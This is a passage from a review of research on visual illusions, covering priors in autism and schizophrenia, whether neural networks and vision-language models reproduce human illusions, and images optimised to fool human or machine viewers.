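Eighteen autistic and 18 typically developing children played a game about a bee that fills empty honeycomb cells. On each trial, the child saw seven shaded hexagons at one of 24 rotations and said whether the middle one looked hollow and needed filling. The answers over 120 trials showed where each child assumed the light was. The assumed light position averaged 12.7 degrees left of vertical for the autistic children, 12.5 degrees for the other children and 12.1 degrees for a group of 15 adults. The data were about 6.6 times as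 probable if the groups had the same leftward bias as if they differed.

This is good evidence that autistic children assume light comes from the usual direction, but weaker evidence about how strongly they assume it. A child with a weak prior centred on the same direction would answer less consistently, though the estimated direction could be the same on average.

Other work does suggest that autistic people use some priors differently. Croydon and colleagues describe an earlier study in which children reproduced time intervals. People usually pull their answers towards the average interval, and a Bayesian observer with a poor sense of timing should do so strongly. The autistic children's answers shifted towards the average much less than a model predicted from their timing ability. The 2025 study cites several groups who think that autistic people have difficulty updating priors when circumstances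 change, but that their long-established priors work normally. If illusions depend on priors at all, most depend on long-established ones, so this would explain why autistic people see them normally.

### The hollow mask

Research on schizophrenia has relied heavily on the hollow-mask illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary protruding face. The illusion is strong enough to override binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that signals depth. *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?* (Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta, 2012) reports that observers' eyes turned inwards or outwards to match the depth they saw rather than the real depth, though only about half as far as for a normal mask.

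Viewing conditions also affect the hollow-face illusion. In *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, Koessler and Hill (2015) explain that a hollow mask looks hollow from close up, even with one eye shut, but appears to protrude from farther away. They strengthened the illusion by having people look through pinholes, which remove most of the depth information the eye gets from focusing. As Bayesian accounts predict, people rely more on the prior that faces protrude when the sensory evidence is poor.

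People with schizophrenia are more likely than healthy people to see a hollow mask as hollow. *A review of abnormalities in the perception of visual illusions in schizophrenia* (King, Hodgekins and colleagues, 2016) describes several experiments that found this. In one, Danai Dima and colleagues compared 13 patients with 16 healthy people in 2009. They also scanned participants' brains and used dynamic causal modelling, a statistical method that compares models of how brain areas influence one another. In the healthy group, the mask changed the influence of an area in the parietal lobe on the lateral occipital cortex, which helps to process the shapes of objects. In the patients, the best model instead had signals running forwards from the first visual area to the lateral occipital cortex.

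King and colleagues interpret this as a weakening of top-down control, the influence of knowledge and context on earlier stages of vision. The difference between the groups fits that idea, but the groups also saw different things. Seeing a hollow face might itself produce a different pattern of signals, so the scans could show a result of the percept as well as its cause.

Weaker illusions of reversed depth aren't specific to schizophrenia. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* (Notredame, Pins and colleagues, 2014) lists studies that also found them in volunteers who had taken THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, in people deprived of sleep and in patients withdrawing from alcohol. *State anxiety influences P300 and P600 event-related potentials over parietal regions* adds people with anxiety to this list. Faces may also provoke different emotions in patients and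 healthy people, and *Hughes's Reverspectives* suggests avoiding this problem by using reverspectives, paintings on protruding surfaces whose painted perspective makes near parts look far away.

### Other illusions in schizophrenia

If schizophrenia generally weakened priors or the use of context, other illusions should shrink as well. The results King and colleagues collected don't show this.

| Illusion | Patients compared with healthy people |
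| --- | --- |
| Hollow mask | Weaker in every study, but not at every stage of illness |
| A patch whose contrast looks lower inside a high-contrast ring | Weaker in four studies |
| Ebbinghaus | Weaker in some studies, mainly in patients with disorganised thinking; no difference in another |
| Müller-Lyer | Usually stronger or no different |
| Ponzo | Weaker in the only study |
| Poggendorff and Sander parallelogram | No difference in the only study |
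| Brightness contrast | No difference in two studies |

The results for the Müller-Lyer, Ponzo, Poggendorff and Sander illusions include measurements from one experiment with 38 patients and 28 healthy people. There, the patients saw a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion and a weaker Ponzo illusion, and saw the other two normally. A general problem such as poor concentration would not easily strengthen one illusion and weaken the other, because the two tasks are similar. A single weak prior would not easily do so either if Gregory is right that depth cues cause both illusions.

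The stage of the illness may explain part of the disagreement. *The glare illusion in individuals with schizophrenia* reports that several studies found that the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with stage. King and colleagues say they know of no evidence for a weaker Müller-Lyer illusion, but their table includes a study in which people in the early warning phase were more resistant to it than healthy people. The rod-and-frame test, in which a tilted frame makes an upright rod look tilted, has also given null results. Razzak, Jahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Symptom severity is associated with leftward lateralization upon contextual modulation*, cite an earlier study that found the effect to be the same in patients and healthy people.

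### Weak priors, strong priors and hallucinations

Notredame and colleagues describe theories that try to explain how weak priors could lead to the strange beliefs and voices of schizophrenia. In one, the brain gives sensory signals too much weight, so ordinary sensations seem surprising and the person's existing beliefs can't explain them. The person eventually adopts a strange belief that explains them, and keeps it because nothing else makes sense of the experience. Voices might arise in a related way, if the brain fails to damp its response to the expected results of its own actions and inner speech then seems to come from someone else.

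Other researchers think that hallucinations come from priors that are too strong, so people perceive what they expect. Giving too much weight to either the prior or the sensory evidence can produce the same false voice. Suppose that a faint noise is twice as probable if somebody spoke, but the prior odds are 4 to 1 against anyone speaking. The posterior probability of a voice is 33%, but it rises to 67% if the brain counts the sensory evidence three times. Now suppose that a listener expects a voice, at odds of 2 to 1, and the sound is three times as probable if nobody spoke. The correct probability is 40%, but counting the prior three times gives 73%. Notredame and colleagues call these errors circular inference and trace them to a failure of the inhibition that normally stops signals from echoing between levels of the brain.

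The hollow-mask illusion distinguishes these faults better than hallucinations do. The illusion should be weaker if patients give too much weight to sensory evidence and stronger if they give too much weight to the prior, so their results favour the first fault, at least for the shapes of faces. The same patients could still have overly strong priors about voices. King and colleagues think that resistance to illusions has more to do with visual distortions, in which real objects look altered, than with hallucinations.

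### Medication, attention and stage of illness

Most studies tested patients who had been ill and taking medication for years. In a pilot study of only four patients, those on the highest doses of antipsychotics made the largest errors on the Müller-Lyer figure. Medication might therefore explain some of the stronger Müller-Lyer illusions reported in patients.

Notredame and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain why patients with schizophrenia judge some illusions more accurately than healthy people. Whether it can depends on how the experiment measures the illusion. Suppose a figure fools everyone on 90% of trials when they are paying attention. Someone who stops paying attention on a fifth of the trials and guesses between two answers will give the fooled answer on only 82%, and so seem more resistant. In the largest study of the contrast illusion in King and colleagues' table,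 with 153 patients and 137 healthy people, the illusion was weaker in the patients, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for lapses of attention.

Researchers also disagree about how to rule out differences in the way people answer. King and colleagues criticise forced-choice tasks and suggest alternatives, including adjustment. Manning and colleagues found a difference in autism only when they used adjustment, and they trust their redesigned forced-choice task more. Testing the same participants with both methods would show whether a result depends on the method.

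A weaker hollow-mask illusion is the most consistent finding on illusions in schizophrenia, but it may reflect how ill patients are when tested. One team tested 20 patients during a hospital stay and compared them with 15 healthy people. The patients resisted the illusion more in the first and third weeks, but the difference was gone a week before discharge. By then, they had fewer symptoms, but they had also had more treatment and had already seen the mask twice.

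## Whether artificial networks see human illusions

Engineers can choose every picture a deep network learns from, which is impossible with a child or a patient. If a network trained only on ordinary scenes makes the same errors as people on classic illusions, then experience of ordinary scenes may be enough to cause those errors. Researchers have been testing this since at least 2018, with mixed results.

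### What counts as an illusion in a network

Most networks can't describe what they see, so researchers have to decide what counts as an illusion. One option is to use the network's output. If a program that removes noise from pictures receives two identical grey patches and returns one lighter than the other, the difference is the illusion. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines the network's "*perception*" as its output values at the two patches.

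Researchers can also train a simple formula to estimate a property, such as an object's position, from a network's internal activity, then check whether the estimate shifts when a person's perception would. They can ask a vision-language model about the picture directly, but its answer may come from what people have written about illusions rather than from the picture.

Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues used the first approach in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018). They passed coloured versions of five illusions, including White's effect, through networks built to restore pictures. The denoising and deblurring networks each shifted the colours in the direction people see for four of the five figures, but each missed a different one. A slight shift in one colour channel counted as a match, so these results show the direction of the illusion but little about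 its size.

Neighbouring points in photographs tend to be similar, so a good denoiser estimates each pixel partly from the pixels around it. It does this even when the picture has no noise, so some error is expected, and the direction of the error is more informative. For example, with invented weights, a network might return 1.1 times the value of a patch minus 0.1 times the value of its surround. It would then return 0.53 for a patch of 0.5 on a dark surround of 0.2, and 0.47 for the same patch on a light surround of 0.8, which matches the human illusion of simultaneous contrast. With weights of 0.9 and plus 0.1, the two results swap, which is the reverse of the human illusion.

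Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024), in *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye's Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, trained networks to tell horizontal bars from tilted ones, using pictures without any illusion. They then showed the networks horizontal bars that look tilted to people, and the networks made human-like errors.

### PredNet and the rotating snakes

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known early match with human illusions in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*. They used PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. Each layer predicts its own input and passes on only the error, a design based on predictive coding (also called predictive processing). They trained it on videos from cameras that people wore on their caps while walking around Disney World.

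The researchers gave PredNet 20 identical frames of the rotating snakes and had it predict the next ones. A separate program then measured the motion between successive predicted frames. The predicted wheels turned in the direction people see, and control images produced no motion, according to Eiji Watanabe's institute, the National Institute for Basic Biology (2018). Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) followed up with 1,500 pictures and found that such networks clearly separated a group of motion illusions from other images (*Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*).

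Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) replicated the main result with the same network in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*. They also showed the network single pairs of neighbouring elements from the snakes, and most pairs produced motion in the same direction, as they do for people. Simple motion-detector accounts, including the one Bach helped to develop, allow some pairs to produce motion in the opposite direction.

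But PredNet predicted no rotation for a greyscale version of the snakes, which works well on people. Kirubeswaran and Storrs then trained ten new copies of PredNet on the same videos, each starting from different random weights. Some reproduced the illusion and others did not, and results for the simplified figures also varied between copies. None predicted motion for the greyscale snakes, nor did ten more copies trained on greyscale video.

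Copies of the network with the same design and training differed in whether they showed the illusion, so neither design nor training can explain the difference. The original match depended partly on the team's random starting weights. This is a serious problem for the claim that predictive coding explains the illusion.

The illusion may also have different causes in the network and in people. The neuroscientist Susana Martínez-Conde says in Discover's *Optical Illusions Can Trick Artificial Intelligence, Just Like They Fool Us* that the snakes don't appear to rotate if the eyes don't move, whereas PredNet received 20 frames with no movement. Not everyone sees the rotation, either. The same article describes a 2026 study in which everyone in a group with an average age of about 23 saw it, but only 16% of a group averaging 74 did.

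### Ten motion models and simulated eye movements

Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, added the eye movements. They tested ten models that estimate motion from video, under four conditions: a still picture, a picture that suddenly appears, and a picture that jumps a little or a lot, as the image on the retina does when the eyes move. They scored each model by comparing its estimated motion with a steady anticlockwise rotation:

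$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{P} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{R} \rVert}.$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the motion the model predicts at point $i$, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the motion a rotating wheel would have there, and the denominator normalizes for the overall size of each set of motions. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means rotation in the opposite direction. If the model predicts only a sideways shift of the whole picture, the score is about 0, because the shift agrees with the rotation on one side of the wheel and opposes it on the other. The score ignores strength, so a model could score well with a very faint rotation.

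Nine of the ten models correctly detected rotation when the wheel really turned, but most scored near zero on the illusion. Only Dual, a model that borrows features from the primate brain, came close to what people report, and mainly with the small jumps. Its score was positive for the grey and blue-yellow versions, near zero for their control images, and often negative for the red-green version, although people see that version rotate anticlockwise too. Another model had previously reproduced reverse-phi, but it detected mostly vertical motion here. A model that matches people on one motion illusion may therefore not match them on another.

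Dual succeeds only in part. Rosario and colleagues found that this partial success depended on both of its motion channels and on a later stage that combines local signals across the picture. This fits the idea that many small false signals add up to one rotation, but it doesn't settle how the illusion arises in people. In a related conference abstract, *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026) write that no explanation of the rotating snakes is generally accepted.

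### Colours on a black-and-white disc

Benham's top is a disc patterned with black and white areas and arcs. When it spins, people see faint colours that aren't there. Researchers have known about such colours for some 200 years, and many trace them to the retina. In *Predictive Networks Generate Motion-Induced Color Illusions*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Kyohei Ueda, Lana Sinapayen and Eiji Watanabe showed the spinning disc to networks trained to predict the next frame of natural videos. The networks' predicted frames contained colour, although the frames of the disc had none.

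National Institute for Basic Biology's *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026) reports that when the team changed the networks' training videos, the illusory colours depended on the colours of the moving objects in those videos. This held for natural scenes, computer graphics and simple animations of moving red, green and blue squares. The team proposes that the networks learn which colours go with which motions, treat the top's arcs as moving objects and fill in the colours.

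Showing that the illusion changes with the training, as Rideaux and Welchman did with MotionNet, is much better evidence than a single match. It doesn't show that people acquire the illusion this way, but the disc experiment suggests a test on people. If the explanation applies to them, the colours they see should depend partly on the colours of the moving things around them. Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) reports that the networks' colours also changed as people's do when the arcs moved or the disc reversed. The article treats this as confirming that feedback in the brain causes the colours, but the institute claims only that prediction may contribute alongside the retina.

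Illusory contours can arise from inference too. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* describes a model that learned to recognise regular shapes. Given figures in which people see edges that aren't there, the model filled in the missing edges as part of the best explanation of the whole picture. This supports the logic of the inference account of the Kanizsa triangle. But because the model was built to look for such explanations, the result is weak evidence about what an ordinary network would learn.

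### Motion aftereffects in people, monkeys and networks

After someone stares at a pattern drifting to the right, a stationary object appears slightly to the left of its true position. At York University in Canada, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues used this motion aftereffect to compare people, monkeys and artificial networks in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (2026). The work has since appeared in *Current Biology*, according to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026).

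Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, with 3-second top-ups later. They then saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. On average, the clicks shifted 0.20 degrees left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees right after leftward motion, with no shift up or down. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

The team also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the ventral stream. They trained a linear formula to read an object's position from cell activity recorded before the monkeys saw any drifting stripes, then applied it to recordings made afterwards. The decoded position shifted 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion. It shifted 0.14 degrees to the right after leftward motion, which was not significant (p = 0.33), but the difference between the two conditions was clear.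 The asymmetry could come from a general leftward drift added to equal and opposite aftereffects, or from an aftereffect that occurs in only one direction.

| System | Gap between the positions after leftward and rightward motion |
| --- | --- |
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque cortex | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a video network | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN, a network with feedback | −0.002° |
| Five object-recognition networks with added fatigue | 0.002° or less |

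An ordinary object-recognition network couldn't have shown the effect, because its output depends only on the current image, and the test image was the same each time. Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore made the units in such networks fatigue, with each unit's response fading at rates measured in the monkeys' cells. *Adding a cellular adaptation mechanism to artificial neural networks* reports that this kind of fading can reproduce some signs of adaptation in the brain. In Yakubovskaya and colleagues' networks, it made the position readings noisier, as in the monkeys, but did not shift them in the right directions.

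The two networks that process sequences are a fairer test, and the claim that networks lack the effect needs some care when applied to them. SlowFast's gap was about a seventeenth of people's but went the same way. With a standard deviation of 0.024 degrees over 40 images, it was about five standard errors from zero. The full title of an earlier conference abstract from York, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT*, also describes SlowFast as showing the bias. The 2026 paper supports the narrower conclusion that the networks it tested have no aftereffect close to human size.

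Yakubovskaya and colleagues worked out how adaptation transformed the monkeys' cell activity and applied the same transformation to the networks' internal activity. The position readings then shifted as they do in people. The networks' code can therefore express the illusion, but the transformation that produced it here came from the monkeys' data.

### When a model has read about the figure

Vision-language models pose a different problem because their training data include the famous figures and explanations of them. A model can therefore give the right answer without comparing anything in the picture.

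*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, a test designed to detect this. It covers 27 classic illusions. Each has original figures, where the familiar answer is correct, and altered figures, where a change in length, size, contrast or tilt reverses the correct answer. Matching control images leave out the inducers. Every image comes with two opposite questions, such as whether two discs are the same and whether they are different, and a model scores only if it answers both correctly.

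GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. Random guessing between two answers would get both versions right 25% of the time, so GPT-5 wasn't guessing. On the altered illusions, it mostly gave the textbook answer even though the changes had made that answer wrong. Averaging the two scores gives 48%, which looks like chance and would have hidden this pattern.

The control images tell us how much of the collapse came from the illusion figure. Sun and colleagues divide the drop on the illusions by the drop on the controls:

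$$R = \frac{91.72 - 4.45}{96.55 - 52.24} = \frac{87.27}{44.31} \approx 1.97.$$

GPT-5's performance therefore dropped about twice as much when the familiar inducers were present. But it also failed on nearly half the altered controls, which contained no illusion to remember, so part of its difficulty was noticing a difference between two shapes.

The fifteen models tested did not all fail in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a ratio of 1.30, while Alibaba's Qwen models all had ratios below 1, which Sun and colleagues attribute to limits in how those models process images. The smallest Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer to opposite questions 47% of the time, so its answers provide very little evidence about illusions.

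### Watanabe's eight instructions

Eiji Watanabe returned to the subject in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026). He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, varying their colours, sizes and positions. Each illusion had a normal version, a version with the inducers reversed and a control without them. He tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two Anthropic models, on the pictures, each with and without "thinking", in which the model works through a question before it answers.

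He asked about every picture with eight levels of instruction. At the lowest, he made a false claim, for example that the line that looks shorter is actually slightly longer, and then asked which looks longer. At the second, he only asked how the picture looks. At the other six, he in turn warned the model not to be fooled, asked which line is actually longer, said that the figure is an illusion, named the type of illusion, named the specific illusion, and stated the true answer before asking how the picture looks. With three wordings of each prompt and 16 repetitions, this gave 460,800 answers.

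A raw count of illusion answers would be misleading, because a model might tend to answer "top" whatever the picture shows. For figures with two sides to compare, Watanabe took only the answers that named a side, calculated the share that named the side the illusion favours, and averaged this share over the normal and reversed versions. A model that says "top" 90% of the time regardless of the picture would give the illusion answer 90% of the time in the normal version, where the top line should look longer, and 10% of the time in the reversed version. Its average would be 50%, so any score above that means the answers followed the inducers. For yes-or-no figures, such as whether a triangle is visible, he subtracted the share of "yes" answers to the control images from the share for the illusion images.

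| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers after hearing the truth | Side answers that followed the illusion, after hearing the truth | Illusions where the picture drove the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | 13% | 71% | 55% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 77% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet | 0.4% | 89% | 81% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 85% | 16 of 25 |

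Haiku without thinking shows why the correction matters. Its choice of side was close to chance, even though it gave the illusion answer 71% of the time after being told the truth, a rate that could be mistaken for a strong human-like illusion. Sonnet's answers did follow the inducers, perfectly for the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and simultaneous contrast figures, but they didn't follow them for the Ponzo figure, which is almost as famous.

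Some answers clearly came from recognising the figure. Both models reported a triangle among Kanizsa discs turned outwards in 90% to 100% of cases, and Sonnet did so more often than for the real illusion. Both also said that the control version of the rotating snakes rotated, that control versions of two other motion illusions moved or shimmered, and that rings without a twist formed a spiral. But Sonnet with thinking also named the correct direction of rotation for the real snakes in 99% of its side answers, which it could have done by seeing something like motion or by knowing how the order of the greys relates to the direction. Watanabe says that his data can't distinguish a percept from learned knowledge of how people describe such figures.

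The false claims in the prompts give slightly better evidence that the picture matters. Sonnet mostly agreed with a false claim about which side was larger when the image was a control, but on the illusions it contradicted the claim and named the side that the illusion favours. In those cases, the picture, or Sonnet's recognition of it, outweighed the prompt.

The models could have given their near-perfect answers about the physical fact without comparing anything. In every two-sided illusion in the set, the two things compared were equal, so a model that recognised the figure and replied "same" would always be right. Watanabe included real differences of 10%, which the models mostly detected, but only in control images without inducers. GPT-5 failed in VI-Probe when a familiar figure contained a real difference. Wincza's radiologists judged that combination, and the same design would work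 here. Gradually increasing the real difference until a model changed its answer would also give an illusion magnitude to compare with people's.

Watanabe lists other limits. He tested two models from one company and collected no human data, so he took the expected direction of each illusion from the literature. The question "even so, which line looks longer?" also invites a model to choose one line, even though "same" was an option.

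### What a match or a mismatch shows

Networks that learn from ordinary scenes and then make the same errors as humans support part of the sensible-prior account. They show that regularities in natural images can be enough to produce an illusion, without human biology or exposure to the figure. The strongest evidence comes from the experiments on MotionNet and the spinning disc, where changing the regularities changed the error. PredNet's response to the snakes figure is much weaker evidence, because copies trained on the same data responded differently. Vision-language models provide almost no evidence, because their training text already includes people's descriptions of what they see in illusions.

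Reproducing a human error also doesn't show that the error is sensible. On this account, the rule behind an illusion improves vision in ordinary conditions, and testing that means removing the rule and measuring what gets worse. Weiss and colleagues' model passed a version of this test when it estimated naturalistic motion more accurately with its prior than without it. Rosario and colleagues suggest that models with human biases may cope better with the real world, but reproducing the Rotating Snakes illusion is not evidence that they do.

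Whether a network without an illusion sees better depends on its task. In the checker shadow picture, a network that reports that the two squares are the same grey is right about the image, which is what a program that prints pictures needs. But a robot that used this network to sort real tiles by their paint would put the light tile in shadow with the dark ones, and it would sort better if it had the human illusion.

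The motion aftereffect is harder to defend in this way. Neuroscience News presents it as a sign of efficient computation that AI vision must copy to work well with people. Adaptation may well help vision in other ways, such as noticing changes in a moving scene. But the aftereffect makes an object appear about a fifth of a degree from where it is, and a robot reaching for the object is better off without that shift. A network's lack of the shift therefore counts against it as a model of the brain but not as an accurate camera.

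A network that shares an illusion with animals can still be vulnerable to attack. Both reverse-phi, which animals also see, and an optimised texture fooled Garcia-Duran and colleagues' simulated fly.

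## Images optimised to fool human viewers

Garcia-Duran and colleagues could optimise a texture against their simulated fly because they had its weights. Nobody has the weights of a human brain, so researchers search on a model of human vision instead and then show the results to people. Several things have to hold for this to work:

- The model has to make the same mistake as people on the kind of picture in question.
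- The model and people have to keep agreeing as the search goes on. A search rewards any picture that produces a large error in the model, including errors that people don't share.
- Some property of the picture has to stay fixed, such as the grey of a patch. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell a mistake from a correct report of a changed picture.
- The test on people needs control images with changes of the same size, because any heavy alteration makes people less accurate.

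The second requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose the illusion strength a model predicts for a picture is the strength people would perceive plus an unrelated error, and that the perceived strength and the error vary equally from picture to picture. A search that keeps the picture with the highest prediction will then find, on average, an illusion half as strong as predicted.

### Searching for new illusions

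Williams and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Optical Illusions Images Dataset*, tried to generate illusions without a model of human vision. They collected 6,725 pictures from two illusion websites and trained a generative adversarial network on a hand-picked subset. In such a network, a generator makes pictures and a discriminator tries to tell them from the real examples. After seven hours of training, it had produced nothing of value. They hadn't tuned its settings, so the failure doesn't rule out the approach. They also pointed out that an artist can look at a figure and change whatever weakens the effect, whereas this network could only compare pictures with other pictures. They suggested adding human feedback or a stand-in for human vision that the network would try to fool.

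Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a model of vision in place of a human viewer. Their generator draws a background, and the program pastes two identical grey squares onto it. A discriminator checks that the background resembles a collection of real textures, and a fixed model of vision processes the whole picture. Training pushes the generator towards backgrounds that resemble the textures and make the vision model's outputs differ between the two squares. For the vision model, they tried Blakeslee and McCourt's ODOG filters and a small network that removes blur and noise.

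With the texture judge switched off, the search started from an untrained generator and produced the same image every time. The image was a version of simultaneous contrast, a classic illusion, which the search found without any examples to copy.

Ten observers then looked at 100 pictures, drawn at random from those the model had rated as illusions, and said which square was lighter or that they saw no difference. They chose the intended square 69.5% of the time, saw no difference 22.8% of the time and chose the other square 7.7% of the time. People who were guessing would have chosen the two squares about equally often, so the nine-to-one ratio is good evidence that the illusions work, but not much evidence of how strong they are. In one of the method's other tests, which used striped patches, it failed when the stripes were at 45 degrees, because the model registered a difference in contrast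 that was too weak for people to see.

In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and make new ones by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. Running the steps in reverse turns an existing picture into noise:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,n_t, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1.$$

Here $x_0$ is the picture, $x_t$ is its state after $t$ steps, and $n_t$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The weight $a_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so noise gradually replaces the picture. When they did this to the simultaneous contrast figure, the two equal greys became different within 20 steps, in the direction people see. They think the model pulls an unusual picture towards the natural images it was trained on, and that human vision does something similar. This is close to Purves's account.

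To make a new illusion, the user describes a scene in words, marks the target patches, gives them identical colours and specifies how each should look. At each step, the program computes

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{VI} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{sim}.$$

The first term is the gap between each patch's average colour at that step and the colour it should appear to have. The second keeps the patches from looking pasted in, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms. The program then changes the picture slightly to lower $\mathcal{L}$ and goes on to the next step. Gomez-Villa and colleagues report that the resulting pictures also fooled people. Because the scenes can be realistic, some may work as the checker shadow does, by depicting shade or coloured light. Viewers would then misjudge the pixel colours while judging the depicted scene correctly.

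Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, searched for illusory motion instead, using PredNet, the video-predicting network that had earlier reproduced the rotating snakes. An evolutionary program generates pictures made of concentric bands, with the pattern reversed in neighbouring bands. It scores each picture on the motion that PredNet predicts in it, measured in the same way as for the snakes, and carries the best pictures into the next round with small random changes. The score is weighted 70% on how well the motions line up and 30% on their strength, and the search stops when it reaches 0.8 out of 1.

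In 2025, they showed 293 people eight of these pictures and two human-designed illusions. They scaled each person's motion ratings so that the strongest was 1. The median rating was 1 for the rotating snakes and 0.25 for the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, an older figure made of repeating light-to-dark gradients. The two black-and-white pictures that PredNet predicted would rotate scored between them, and most people saw some motion in both. The colour pictures had a median of 0, as did a control for which PredNet predicted no motion. People also tended to see rotation even when PredNet had predicted expansion or shrinking.

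This is better than chance but a weak match, and it can't be attributed to PredNet alone. Earlier scoring rules produced pictures for which PredNet predicted motion but people saw none. Sinapayen and Watanabe reached the final rule by trial and error, and can't explain why most of its conditions help. What people saw therefore probably guided the search too. The banded layout also resembles the Rotating Snakes illusion, although Sinapayen and Watanabe report that the layout doesn't produce apparent motion when filled with random colours.

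Among 1,500 ordinary images, Kobayashi and colleagues found one photograph and one painting in which PredNet predicted large motions where people see none. They cut a tiny strip from each, repeated it 20 times and bent the row into a ring. Five people, two of them authors, watched the rings from the corner of the eye while the experimenters turned them at various speeds to find the speed at which they seemed still. All five saw illusory rotation, of 0.18 to 0.48 degrees per second for the photograph's ring and 0.29 to 0.96 for the painting's. They agreed on the direction for each ring, but PredNet had predicted it correctly for only one of the two, no better than guessing. The experiment also included no rings made from strips where PredNet predicted little motion, and many uneven strips may seem to turn when repeated in a circle, whatever the network predicts.

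### Altering photographs

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether changes optimised to fool networks also affect people. They optimised each change against ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. In the main test, no pixel value moved by more than 32 steps out of 255, a change large enough for people to see. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and chose between two similar categories (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). They made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on clean ones, and generally more than on photographs with the same change added upside down, which controls for the loss of image quality. In a further test, where neither answer was right, changes of up to 40 steps made people more likely to choose the category the change was optimised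 for. These results are limited because people had hardly any time to look and the categories already resemble each other. Elsayed and colleagues chose a brief display so that subtle effects would show up, and they accept that people with unlimited time generally still see the original object. The study is therefore good evidence that people and networks share a bias at first glance, but it provides little evidence about whether people would make these mistakes if they looked carefully.

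*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a later summary, describes a test with much smaller changes. People saw two versions of one photograph, such as a vase altered to make a network answer "cat" and the same vase altered to make it answer "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, they chose the "cat" version more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. That is just inside the limit in the crocodile conjecture, but people still clearly saw a vase and typically felt they were guessing.

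Gaziv and colleagues produced much larger effects by using robust models. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three trained to resist changes with an L2 norm of up to 1, 3 or 10. Each version altered photographs by an L2 norm of up to 30, and 119 people recruited online sorted the images into nine animal categories. Changes from the ordinary network had very little effect. With the version trained at 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the changes were designed to suggest a category chosen in advance, 60% picked it, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The disruption was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the objection about brief viewing applies much less.

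A change with a norm of 30, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, moves each by about 0.08, or 20 steps out of 255. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Random changes of up to 30 don't stop people recognising objects, and blending a photograph towards a real picture of the target category, within the same limit, didn't fool them either. Human vision is therefore much more sensitive to some changes than to others of equal size, and robust models can find some of the changes that fool people.

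The effect shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller, though. Even with the most efficient model, changes needed a norm of about 9 before more than 10% of people chose the target. Any change within the crocodile conjecture's limit has a norm of at most 3.9, and at that size these models have changed very few people's choices. This supports the conjecture, although a better model of human vision might produce more effective changes.

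### Images that divide viewers

Researchers can also aim for disagreement. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made handwritten digits that fall between two categories. Some of their images came from a diffusion model steered by two classifiers at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(p_1, q_1) + H(p_2, q_2).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifiers' probabilities for each digit, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their targets (for example, a 3 and a 7), and $H$ measures the mismatch between probabilities and targets. The diffusion model keeps the result looking like handwriting, which a search on raw pixels often fails to do. Excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing check trials left 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits, though for some of these images nearly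 everyone chose the same digit. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) extends the method to facial expressions, with 1,678 images and 66 participants.

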